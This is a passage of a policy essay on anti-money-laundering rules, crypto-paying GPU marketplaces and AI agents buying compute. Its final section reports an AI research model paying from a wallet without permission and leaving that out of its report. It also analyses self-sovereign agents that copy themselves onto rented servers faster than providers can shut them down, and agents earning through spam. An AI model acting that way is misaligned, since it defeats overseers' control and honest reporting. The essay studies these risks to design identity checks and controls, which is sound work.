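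These AML rules were still unfinished in October 2026, when the main US bank regulator issued its other rules under the GENIUS Act, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The agencies proposed a 12-month wait after the final version (Mayer Brown, 2026), so on that timetable the rules can't apply before late October 2027.

Under a June 2026 proposal, issuers also wouldn't have to identify everyone who holds their coins, only the customers who deal with them directly. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that the agencies considered checks on every holder and rejected them as unfeasible. This seems right, since a stablecoin can change hands many times a day. But someone who gets a stablecoin like USDT from a friend or a lax exchange and spends it on a server would never go through the issuer's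 identity check. The issuer could only freeze the coins after somebody noticed a problem.

### What prosecution changed at Binance

Binance, the world's largest exchange, also spent years without proper checks. Until August 2021 a customer could open an account with just an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoin a day. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking US AML and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. FinCEN said Binance had never filed a suspicious-activity report and had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions.

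Binance's clearest change was in identification. It began requiring documents from new customers in August 2021, when it was already under investigation, and from its remaining existing customers in 2022. The settlement then required it to accept outside monitors, review past transactions and report the suspicious ones. Garantex, by contrast, responded to pressure by putting its effort into hiding its wallets.

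The difference probably comes largely from what each company could lose. Binance wanted customers, banking partners and licences all over the world. Garantex mostly served Russia, where US prosecutors couldn't reach it, and its managers could start again under a new name.

Binance's improvement was also incomplete. ICIJ reported in November 2025 that more than $400 million from Huione, the Cambodian group with the unfreezable stablecoin, had reached Binance accounts in the year to July 2025, when the monitors were already in place. An exchange can't prevent coins from arriving, so customers may not have been able to spend them all, but a few missed alerts can't explain a total that large. The personal consequences were also light for Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who served four months in prison and was pardoned by President Trump in October 2025.

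### Do AML rules work?

In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol argued that AML rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. The UN's drugs and crime office had made a similar estimate, about 0.2 percent, in 2011. These percentages are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. But even if the total were a tenth of what Pol assumed, the authorities would still recover only about 1 percent.

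The $26 million frozen in March 2025 is 0.03 percent of the $96 billion that went through Garantex, but 26 percent of the $100 million that the Treasury had linked to criminals by 2022. Neither percentage is a good measure of enforcement success, because the $96 billion includes plenty of honest trading and the $100 million leaves out crime that nobody traced.

Defenders of the rules reply that seized money is the wrong measure, because Pol's percentage doesn't count how the rules help investigators and deter some criminals. The rules do help investigators, who can usually link traced money to a person only through a name that an exchange or bank recorded.

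Deterrence is harder to establish, but Grinex offers one of the few before-and-after comparisons. By Sypalo's figures, monthly flows between Grinex and other centralised exchanges (ordinary ones, run by a company) fell by roughly three-quarters after the US sanctioned Grinex, from about $650 million to about $170 million, so the stricter exchanges did pull back. But Grinex's total monthly volume fell by only 12.8 percent, which suggests that most of the business continued through other routes. Sypalo also says much of the trading in A7A5 was wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy, so the 12.8 percent figure may understate the real loss of business.

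The commission that money launderers charge is another measure of deterrence, since nobody would pay one if moving criminal money were easy. At an assumed 10 percent, a gang would need $16,000 of criminal money to pay the $14,400 monthly rent on an eight-H100 server. A profitable gang would pay the extra $1,600 as a kind of tax on its crimes.

So Pol is probably right that the rules intercept very little, and his critics are right that interception isn't the only benefit. Nobody has measured how much more crime there would be without the rules, and since they cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, their defenders ought to have better evidence. Pol's point matters more for compute than for most crimes, because investigators can still seize a drug dealer's house years later but can't recover a month of used compute.

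### What a compute provider inherits

The indictment describes Garantex renting servers for its own website and operations. On April 6, 2022, the day after the sanctions, Besciokov told a server company by email that he could no longer use US providers. Prosecutors say he nevertheless rented servers from a US provider from that day on, and paid at least once through a US payment company. The indictment doesn't mention accelerators, which an exchange has little use for. The rental didn't depend on a lax exchange, since two US companies took the payment without realising, or without checking, who was behind it.

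Garantex's customers may have bought compute without anyone finding out. A purchase would appear in the exchange's books only as a withdrawal, and investigators have not published those books. FATF warns that criminals may run AI models on their own GPUs to avoid the safeguards on commercial models, but it gives no example of someone buying the GPUs with laundered cryptocurrency.

A provider that accepts cryptocurrency directly, as some GPU marketplaces do, sees the address that paid and can have it screened. If the coins came from a strict exchange, investigators can later ask that exchange for the customer's name, but an exchange like Garantex may only have the name "hacker" on file. The provider has done the same checking in both cases, so the usefulness of its payment record depends on how well the exchange checked its customer's identity.

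A crypto-funded card hides more from the cloud provider. The customer sends coins to a card company, which converts them and issues an ordinary card number, so a large cloud provider sees a normal payment with a matching billing address. The card company should have identified the customer, and if it did, a lax exchange earlier in the chain matters less, but the cloud provider can't easily tell whether it did.

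Larger payments would have been easier to notice here too. Garantex's dealings with the first US exchange averaged about $3.3 million a month, in transactions of about $15,200. A payment of $14,400 would have looked like the others. Rent for 1,000 H100s, at $1.8 million a month, would have been equal to more than half of that monthly total, and someone at the exchange would probably have asked about it.

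Providers that accept stablecoins have a financial reason to check where the money came from. If an issuer traces stolen tokens to a provider's wallet and blocks the wallet, the provider can't spend the payment for compute it has already supplied. Screening each payment before starting the server would reduce that risk and turn away some customers that a lax exchange had let through.

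## GPU marketplaces that accept cryptocurrency

Most businesses that accept cryptocurrency for accelerators are much smaller than AWS or Microsoft, and some own no accelerators. Outside the large clouds, a customer can rent from a specialised GPU cloud, from a marketplace that brokers other people's machines, or through a network where a blockchain matches renters with hosts. This choice largely determines who the legal seller is and who, if anyone, knows the customer's name.

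### Who the seller is

Specialised GPU clouds such as Lambda and Runpod work much like AWS, except that they mostly rent out accelerators. Each provider owns or leases the servers and sells time on them under its own name, so it is the legal seller. It also holds the account, the payment record and the connection logs, so police trying to identify a server's user need to ask only one company.

On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, the machines belong to hosts, who range from people with a single workstation to professional data centres. The rental contract is between the customer and the host, so the seller may be an individual. Because Vast.ai runs the accounts and collects the money, it is the only party likely to know much about both the customer and the host. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds by SemiAnalysis, found that Vast.ai generally shows customers where a machine is but not who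 runs it.

Akash Network uses a blockchain to match renters with hosts. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* describes a reverse auction in which a renter posts an order, such as one H100 and 100 gigabytes of storage. Hosts with a suitable machine bid, the renter picks one, and the blockchain records the lease. In Akash Network's *Terms of Service* (2026), Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, describes the network as a marketplace where providers lease to end users, so the host is again the seller. But no company has to take the order or handle the money. io.net is a similar network that uses the Solana blockchain.

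The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have suited GPU clouds well enough, but it covered any US person who offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A student renting out four gaming cards would apparently have needed a written customer identification programme too. Commerce expected each check to take 20 minutes, while Vast.ai's customers can rent a machine for ten minutes. A workable rule has to place the duty on a business that deals with many customers, such as a marketplace, but a blockchain network may not have such a business.

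### What the companies ask of customers

#### Payment and identity

These companies mostly require payment in advance. Vast.ai explains in *Billing* that customers buy credits and that their machines stop automatically when the credits run out. Runpod's *Billing overview* describes a similar system, and SF Compute, another marketplace, requires payment before the delivery date. Charles Parks could not have run up $3.5 million in unpaid bills under these terms.

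Vast.ai takes cards through Stripe and cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com. These payment processors pass the buyer's money to the merchant and do most of the identity checking. BitPay says the law requires it to collect information about anyone who pays an invoice through it. It uses Sumsub to compare identity documents with a live face scan, although the requirements vary. Runpod tells customers to complete any required know-your-customer (KYC) checks before their first cryptocurrency payment. A buyer may therefore have to show a passport to pay in bitcoin through a processor, but not to pay by card.

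The processors do this because US rules treat them differently from the payer and the recipient. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that FinCEN has distinguished since 2013 between people who use virtual currency and businesses that exchange or administer it. Only those businesses count as money transmitters. A renter who spends their own coins is a user, and a host who accepts coins for the use of a machine probably is too.

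US sanctions enforcement also partly explains BitPay's checks on buyers. According to Dechert's *OFAC Action Against BitPay, Inc. Demonstrates Focus on Digital Currency Industry*, the company's corrective measures around a 2021 case included blocking IP addresses from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. BitPay also began requiring photo identification and a selfie for payments above $3,000.

A payment processor's check is probably better than one a small marketplace would design for itself, because the processor answers to a regulator. But the processor sees only an invoice from a GPU marketplace, not what the customer does with the machine. It also identifies the person who pays, who may not be the person who uses the server.

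Akash lets customers pay by card or from a crypto wallet, and split the two options into separate websites in May 2026. On the managed site, customers sign up with an email address and pay by card. Akash Network's *How Funding Works* explains that the site converts the money into the network's own token and keeps about two days' rent for each job in escrow on the blockchain, so customers never have to handle cryptocurrency. On the other site, according to Akash Network's *Choosing Your Console*, customers pay directly from a self-custodial wallet. No card company or processor can then identify the renter, so investigators would have to trace the coins back to an exchange and rely on it having checked its customers more strictly than Garantex did.

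GPU marketplaces that accept cryptocurrency can choose whether to check their customers' identities. MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (2026) requires a government ID and a liveness check from renters as well as hosts. NEAR AI, which runs a cloud service, reserves the right to ask for identity information.

Marketplaces often know more about their hosts than about their renters. *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* says that Vast.ai requires hosts to verify their identity. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* says that the company also documents the ownership structure and source of funds of its data-centre partners. A bank would ask its customers for this information, but Vast.ai asks the sellers. This makes commercial sense because renters worry about giving their data to a stranger, while hosts who are paid in advance have less to worry about.

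Runpod also limits new accounts to $80 of resources an hour by default. The limit rises automatically with account history, and customers who want a higher limit sooner have to explain their use case to support staff. At $2.50 per H100-hour, $80 pays for 32 H100s, which is more than enough for the eight-accelerator server. A cluster of 1,000 H100s costs $2,500 an hour, about 31 times the limit.

#### Sanctions and abuse reports

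These companies' terms usually address sanctions by having users declare that they are not sanctioned. ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* quotes a clause in which Runpod's customers declare that they are not on a sanctions list, in an embargoed country, or owned by or acting for anyone who is. Akash Network asks its home hosts for a similar declaration. A false declaration gives the company a reason to close the account, but only if someone discovers the lie, and a sanctioned company using a front has already decided to lie. BitPay's IP blocking is a slightly stronger check, though an IP address is weak evidence of a person's location.

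Companies that control the accounts can act on an abuse report fairly easily. Runpod may suspend or terminate the account of a customer who breaks its acceptable-use terms. GPUhub promises in its *Custom Instance Agreement* to suspend service immediately for illegal content, and the agreement allows the company to give the police relevant data.

On a blockchain network, an abuse report may not reach anyone who can identify the renter or stop them from renting again. Suppose someone rents a machine in a host's house and uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital sees the IP address of the host's internet connection, so the police may well start with the host. The host can shut down the job but may know the renter only by a wallet address, and the renter can lease another machine elsewhere.

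Since December 2022, Akash has had a working group on giving hosts control over what runs on their machines. One proposed tool would check jobs against a shared database of unwanted applications, but *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) still lists it as a draft, due for completion at the end of 2026. Such a database would help a host avoid known offensive software, but it wouldn't catch someone using an ordinary language model to write scam messages.

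### How much capacity there is

Reliable GPU counts are hard to find. Vast.ai advertises "hundreds of hosts" and more than 120,000 customers. If it had 500 hosts, averaging four servers each with eight GPUs per server, it would have 16,000 GPUs. That is only a rough guess at the order of magnitude. It is about a sixth of the 100,000 H100s in a cluster that met the temporary definition in Biden's order, and many of Vast.ai's GPUs are gaming cards rather than H100s.

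The figures that blockchain networks publish about themselves need even more caution, because a host can earn tokens by pretending to have hardware. In April 2024, io.net's count of connected GPUs fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000 while the company was dealing with fake machines and changing how hosts authenticated.

Akash's programme for home hosts accepts only two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, but hosts elsewhere on the network offer data-centre accelerators up to the B200. DEXTools, a weak source, reports a plan to acquire 7,200 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators. If each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, together they could perform roughly 2 × 10^25 operations in a month, about as many as outside estimates give for training GPT-4. They would presumably sit together in ordinary data centres, so they would be more like a large cloud with an unusual payment system than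 a network of scattered machines.

Hosts' internet connections vary as much as their chips. *Economics & operations*, a guide to hosting on Vast.ai, gives speeds from 100 megabits per second in a home to more than 10 gigabits per second in a data centre. Vast.ai offers properly connected clusters only on request, so customers who want one have to talk to someone.

### What scattered machines can do

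Scattered machines work well for running a model, as they did for Parks's mining. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can run a model with about 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) if the software stores each in four bits, which takes 15 gigabytes. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, which fits within the 640 gigabytes of an eight-H100 server. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, can also fit on one machine if the user trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Much of the misuse discussed so far, such as writing scam messages in bulk, needs only machines like these.

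Training a large model from scratch is harder. In the standard method, each server trains its own copy of the model on different text, then shares its corrections with the others before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of corrections at two bytes per parameter is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits.

| Connection | Time to send one set of corrections |
|---|---|
| Home, 100 megabits per second | 27 minutes |
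| Data centre's internet link, 10 gigabits per second | 16 seconds |
| Between servers in a cluster, 3,200 gigabits per second | 0.05 seconds |

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If each step covers 4 million tokens and the customer has 112 H100s, the computing part takes

6 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^6 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 112) ≈ 5 seconds.

Even with the data centre's internet link, the servers would spend about three-quarters of their time waiting.

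DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, avoids much of this by having each server train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing the total change. If the servers exchange changes every 100 steps, they compute for about nine minutes and then wait 16 seconds. The home connection would still be too slow without heavy compression.

The company Prime Intellect used this approach in late 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 eight-H100 servers on three continents. In March 2026, a project on the Bittensor blockchain network produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens in a run that outsiders could join without permission. Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as Prime Intellect's model but about a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4. If runs like these kept growing eightfold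 every 16 months, they would reach GPT-4's level around mid-2028. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but it would be unwise to assume that training over the internet will stay small.

Memory is a harder problem to solve. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the corrections and other working data, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes. With DiLoCo, each site has to hold all of it, which takes 25 eight-H100 servers with fast connections between them. A developer could combine several modest clusters this way, but not thousands of gaming PCs. Researchers have also split single models between machines over the internet, but most of those models were much smaller.

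Reliability also falls as the number of servers grows. If each of 125 servers is up 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, all are up at once only 28 percent of the time. Newer training software greatly reduces this problem by letting machines leave and rejoin. But a company spending millions on a model would also be leaving copies of it on strangers' computers, which may deter it more than the slow connections.

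Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, suits scattered machines better because most of the work is producing the attempts, which each machine can do alone. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using contributors' machines around the world to produce the attempts. If developers rely more on this kind of training, poor connections between machines will offer less protection against illicit training.

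### Renting out rented chips

A chip's user can also be a stranger to its owner outside marketplaces and blockchain networks, when an AI developer resells capacity on servers it has rented. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that some AI developers may have committed to more servers than they could use. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of the report, adds that one well-known startup was reselling capacity despite earning tens of millions of dollars a month. Brokers expected more companies to resell capacity between training runs, when rented servers would otherwise sit idle.

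Reselling compute is already an ordinary business. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes a fast-growing group of startups that lease capacity from cloud firms and resell it without owning chips. But these companies have a brand and regular customers, while a developer with three months of unused capacity on its contract mainly wants to recover some of what it pays.

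Suppose an investment company owns 1,000 H100s and leases them to a GPU cloud, which rents them to an AI developer. The developer doesn't need them until spring, so a broker finds a customer who needs them for six weeks. The owner knows the cloud, and the cloud has checked the developer's name, credit and business. The developer may know only the broker, or a company the broker introduced. Everyone in the chain may have honestly checked the next party and still not know who is using the chips.

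The records also get harder to put together. An abuse report about one of the servers goes first to whoever controls its IP address, probably the cloud provider. The provider asks the developer, who asks the broker. If each takes a day to reply, three days pass before anyone can contact the user. The provider may also hesitate to switch off a cluster it believes belongs to a respectable customer.

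Some providers try to prevent resale. Fluidstack, for example, forbids its customers to sell or rent its services to third parties in *Acceptable Use*. Egan and Heim instead wanted providers to look into anyone the customer was renting to. That seems more realistic when companies have idle servers, because a ban gives them a reason to hide resale. A cloud provider could allow resale on condition that the customer names the new user and that user passes the same checks.

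Even in sales between businesses, a seller may not learn who the buyer is until late in the deal. According to NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, users of its matching service must register with a business email address, but the service hides buyers and sellers from each other during selection and negotiation so that they choose on technical grounds. The seller can presumably still check the buyer before signing, but rejecting the buyer at that point would mean losing a nearly finished deal.

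GPU scarcity in early 2026 let providers choose their customers, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply late in the year. Faisal notes that published price indices held fairly steady, so the surplus may be limited to particular companies. Those companies have the strongest reason to accept customers who give an unconvincing account of themselves.

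### The case for open access

Operators argue first that customers should control their own money. Akash Network's *Billing & Credits* lists full custody of funds, instant payment and no intermediaries as benefits of paying from a wallet. Allen and colleagues trace these values to the "cypherpunk" tradition, which also produced end-to-end encrypted messaging and whose followers try not to rely on trusted third parties. A small company may reasonably not want a bank or a rival's cloud to know what it is building, and a dissident has stronger reasons to want privacy.

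Paying from a cryptocurrency wallet gives limited privacy. Akash records leases on a public blockchain, so anyone who links a wallet to a company can see what the company rents. Most honest customers would probably prefer to pay by card, which hides the rental from the public but leaves a record that police can obtain. The host may also be able to see whatever runs on its machine, unless the hardware prevents it.

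The argument about access to payments is stronger. Some people have no bank account, and others live in countries where banks restrict foreign card payments or where providers often reject local cards. Stripe's fraud protection also sometimes blocks legitimate payments, so Runpod recommends setting up a Crypto.com account, and passing its identity checks, as a backup. These are good reasons to accept cryptocurrency but not to skip identification, since a person without a bank account may still have an identity card. Identity checks would still exclude people without documents.

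Akash's history suggests that most developers don't want to pay from a crypto wallet. Its console at first worked only with wallets, and Akash Network's *Console Split* says the company added card payments because wallets created enormous friction for mainstream developers.

Competition is the other main argument. A few companies dominate cloud computing, and a marketplace lets owners of idle machines undercut them. The size of the saving is uncertain, because Allen and colleagues found that decentralised AI projects still need more rigorous cost comparisons with centralised ones. However, fixed compliance costs hurt small sellers more than AWS. Sharing a payment processor's checks reduces this problem, because a marketplace with ten staff can use BitPay's system instead of building its own.

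### Do checks on large clouds move the demand here?

People who steal compute have little reason to move to marketplaces, because they would have to pay in advance. Stricter sign-up checks at AWS would more likely push them towards stolen keys.

A paying criminal who needs one server could move to these marketplaces quite easily, so a rule that covered only the large clouds would probably lose much of its effect on such people. How much that matters depends on the hardware. Someone who can rent a gaming card can also buy one in a shop, so checking every renter of an RTX 4090 would cause a lot of trouble for little benefit. Checks make more sense for an eight-H100 server, because few people could buy one discreetly.

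Companies barred from buying chips would gain less from scattered hosts than from resellers and overseas data centres, which can offer large clusters.

A sensible rule would base identity checks on the size of the rental and require them of whichever business takes the payment, whether a large cloud, a marketplace or a developer with spare servers. When a renter pays a host directly from a wallet, only the host can do the check. Requiring this would be unreasonable for a student renting out four gaming cards but reasonable for a data centre leasing out hundreds of H100s, which has an address, a power contract and probably administrative staff.

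## AI agents as paying customers

An AI agent is a program, so it has no passport or company registration, and no bank can open an account in its name. But it can hold cryptocurrency in a self-custodial wallet, because software can store the wallet's key. Some GPU marketplaces accept payment directly from these wallets, so they could rent a server to an AI agent without knowing it.

Most AI agents that spend money today do so on someone's behalf. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes products that let an agent buy things through a consumer's bank account or card network. In those cases a bank has already identified the customer. An agent with a crypto wallet usually has an owner too, but the seller can't see who it is. The best-known example is a chatbot called Terminal of Truths, which received a wallet containing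 a joke cryptocurrency and promoted the coin until the holding was worth over $1 million.

Agents also make expensive mistakes. Marino and Juels mention one that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip, and another that an attacker tricked into sending $100,000 worth of Ether. A compute seller could receive a payment like this from an agent whose owner never agreed to the purchase and has no bank that can reverse it.

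### How a program pays

Several companies are building payment systems for software customers. One of them, x402, takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a response code in the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, outlines how it works. Suppose an agent wants a set of market prices that costs two cents:

1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server.
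2. The server replies with the price and payment instructions.
3. The agent prepares a payment in a stablecoin and sends it with a new request.
4. A company called a facilitator checks that the payment is valid and settles it.
5. The server sends the data.

A person could buy the same data by opening an account and entering a card number, but that takes a lot of effort for a two-cent purchase. With x402 the agent doesn't need an account, so a seller that relies on sign-up checks has to run them at another point. The facilitator could screen the paying address, as exchanges do, but Gong's outline only requires it to verify and settle the payment.

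A second system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) from Google and a group of payment companies, also handles stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies. Neither system requires sellers to accept unidentified buyers. A provider could accept x402 for a $14,400 server and still require an account, and the extra work would hardly matter for a sale that size.

### The self-sovereign agent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask what an agent would need to keep running with no human paying its bills. They describe four levels:

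- **Level 1:** a person supplies the accounts, the compute and the money, and can stop the agent by cancelling its access.
- **Level 2:** the agent holds its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on one host or account, so closing that account stops it however much money it has.
- **Level 3:** the agent rents further servers and starts copies of itself on them, so losing one server no longer ends the operation.
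- **Level 4:** the agent also changes its own methods and code when platforms change their rules or a source of income dries up.

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

Inference is the cost of running the model, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts. Level 3 depends on two rates:

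λ_spawn > λ_takedown

New copies of an AI agent have to start faster than providers and others shut old ones down. Identity checks mainly affect this condition, because each new copy needs somewhere to run.

Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet but call one a near-term possibility. They point out that the parts already exist separately, including wallets, cloud servers that software can order, and model services that take cryptocurrency.

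### Can an agent cover its costs?

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a 2.5 percent success rate on the Remote Labor Index as evidence that agents were still poor at earning money. This benchmark tests agents on real freelance jobs, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) puts its successor, Fable 5.2, at 41.3 percent in November 2026.

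The benchmark also allows a rough test of the break-even condition. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in total, or about $583 each. If an agent attempts all of them and is paid only for accepted work, its average income per attempt is its success rate times $583.

| Best agent | Accepted projects | Average income per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| At the benchmark's release | 2.5% | $15 |
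| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $241 |

The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. With that limit, Fable 5 would lose up to $58 per attempt. Fable 5.2 would make at least $91 per attempt if it had the same limit, so in theory the best agent may have passed break-even in November 2026.

This calculation assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. That is plausible, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer. But the income would be uneven. Scale, which built the benchmark with the Center, puts the median project at $200, so a few expensive jobs raise the average. At that price, Fable 5.2 would average only $83 per attempt. An agent with no credit and small savings could run out of money while waiting for a big job.

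There are stronger reasons to doubt that an agent could support itself through this work. Agents in the benchmark are given projects, whereas a freelancer has to find clients and keep them happy. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

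Agents are also bad at judging whether their work is finished. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent. An agent with no owner would have to rely on something like that judge to check its work before sending it to a client. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model. A client who opened the files would probably not have hired it again.

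Competition may be the biggest problem. A client who can buy the same model and get the job done for $150 has no reason to keep paying a stranger's agent $583. The agent would need some advantage besides the model, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent only has to be profitable in a few narrow kinds of work, or some of the time. They cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. These are two different systems, and the $32 difference is a very thin margin, but the comparison suggests that a cheap agent with a cheap source of income could cover its running costs.

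They also warn that an agent built to maximise revenue may find that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. This would help it meet the break-even condition but make the persistence condition harder to meet, because victims complain and providers sometimes act on complaints.

### New copies and shutdowns

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose ten copies of an agent are running on rented servers, and each starts a new copy every two weeks on average, a rate of 0.5 per week. Providers close servers slowly, so a copy lasts ten weeks on average, and the takedown rate is 0.1 per week. If both rates stay constant, the expected number of copies after t weeks is

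10 × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t).

If identity checks stop 60 percent of attempts to rent a new server, the spawn rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Separately, if providers respond to abuse faster, so that a copy lasts four weeks instead of ten, the takedown rate rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

| | New copies per copy, per week | Shutdowns per copy, per week | Expected copies after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
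| Neither measure | 0.50 | 0.10 | 546 |
| Identity checks only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 27 |
| Faster abuse response only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 122 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6 |

In this example, each measure alone slows the growth, but only the two together reverse it. After a year with both, the expected number of copies is below one. The identity checks contribute to this even though they let through 40 percent of the attempts.

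The survival condition given by Qu and colleagues suggests that cloud providers and governments could eliminate an agent, although they argue that such control "affects prevalence, not existence". If controls hold the spawn rate below the takedown rate for long enough, the copies die out, and someone would have to launch the agent again. But the controls have to work nearly everywhere. An agent that can rent from any of fifty providers will end up with the ones that don't check customers or respond to abuse, and its survival will depend on the spawn and takedown rates there.

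Money also limits how quickly AI agents can copy themselves. If each copy runs its own model on an eight-H100 server at $14,400 a month, its rent is about $3,360 a week. To start a new copy every five weeks and pay the new copy's first month in advance, it must also save $2,880 a week. It therefore needs about 11 accepted freelance projects a week at $583 each, nearly twice as many as it needs to cover its own rent.

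Copies of an agent are much cheaper to run if they use small ordinary servers and send their questions to a hosted model, but the company hosting the model can then stop them all by closing one account, or a few. Hosted models have the top scores on the Remote Labor Index, so for now an agent that doesn't depend on any one company will be worse at its work.

A shared wallet creates a similar weakness. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: every copy keeps its own earnings, all copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy keeps a wallet and pays the developer a kind of tax. They expect the last two to appear first because the developer makes money from them. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop all the copies by withdrawing the funds, and a stablecoin issuer could do the same by blocking the address. The formula above treats shutdowns as independent, so it overstates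 the copies' safety when one decision can stop them all.

### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Marino and Juels think giving agents cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that ordinary money does not. A bank can freeze an account or halt a payment, but generally nobody can do this on a blockchain. In their example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Even after the police understand the scheme, they may be unable to delete the program or find the owner.

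They would therefore treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, of the kind developers test for before releasing a model. Some tests of whether a model can copy itself already include setting up a Bitcoin wallet. They also want researchers to work on ways to disable smart contracts that agents create, and to adapt fraud detection to recognise agents on a blockchain.

Allen and colleagues argue that a blockchain wallet gives an AI agent automation but not autonomy. The agent can pay without waiting for a human to approve, but whoever runs the servers can still switch it off. They are responding to companies that sell wallets for agents, which often say that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own. They add that agents can also make automatic payments through ordinary financial companies, so even this automation doesn't require a blockchain.

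The two positions are closer than they look, and the papers share an author, Ari Juels. A wallet gets an agent part of the way from Level 1 to Level 2. Switching off the server stops an agent at either level, so Allen and colleagues are right about nearly every agent that exists today. Their answer is weaker against a Level 3 agent, because the person who can switch off the server controls only one copy. It also assumes that this person has noticed something wrong, but a host who gets paid on time and receives no complaints has no reason to look.

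Marino and Juels also accept that someone can intervene at certain points, mainly exchanges and businesses that take cryptocurrency for goods or services. A compute provider that takes cryptocurrency is one of these businesses. An agent that earns coins and spends them on servers might never need an exchange, leaving the provider as the only one that could check the customer's identity.

### Know Your Agent

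Gong proposes five checks, called Know Your Agent, modelled on the checks banks do on customers. They aim to connect what an agent does to a person or company responsible for it, without making the agent a legal person. The checks are shown here for an invented case in which a startup's agent rents an eight-H100 server.

| Check | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | A registered startup with a named director |
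| Capability | What can it do, and with which model and tools? | It can order and set up servers |
| Authority | What may it do, and how much may it spend? | Up to $15,000 a month at two approved providers |
| Provenance | Which instruction led to this action? | The director's request to retrain a customer-service model |
| Recourse | Who can stop it or dispute what it did? | The director can cancel its spending rights, and the provider can suspend the server |

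Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority, since an agent may be able to make a payment that nobody has authorized. According to Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an internal research model had paid fees from a test wallet without permission and had left this out of its final report.

No single business could carry out all five checks. The startup has to decide what its agent may do and keep the records that link a payment to an instruction. Gong wants the firmest limits on the agent, such as spending caps and lists of approved sellers, built into the wallet so they hold even if the agent misbehaves. The compute provider can ask who is behind the agent and make sure it can reach that person quickly. Human approval would be necessary only for unusual or expensive actions, because approving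 every two-cent purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

This works well for a company that wants to control its agent, and such companies will probably adopt much of it even if no law requires it. It does little about an agent whose owner has disappeared or doesn't want to be found, because then nobody sets the limits or keeps the records. In that case, only the businesses the agent deals with can enforce anything. For compute, those are the provider, the payment company and perhaps the stablecoin issuer. Gong writes mainly about finance, where firms already have regulators who can demand these checks, but most compute providers have no such regulator.

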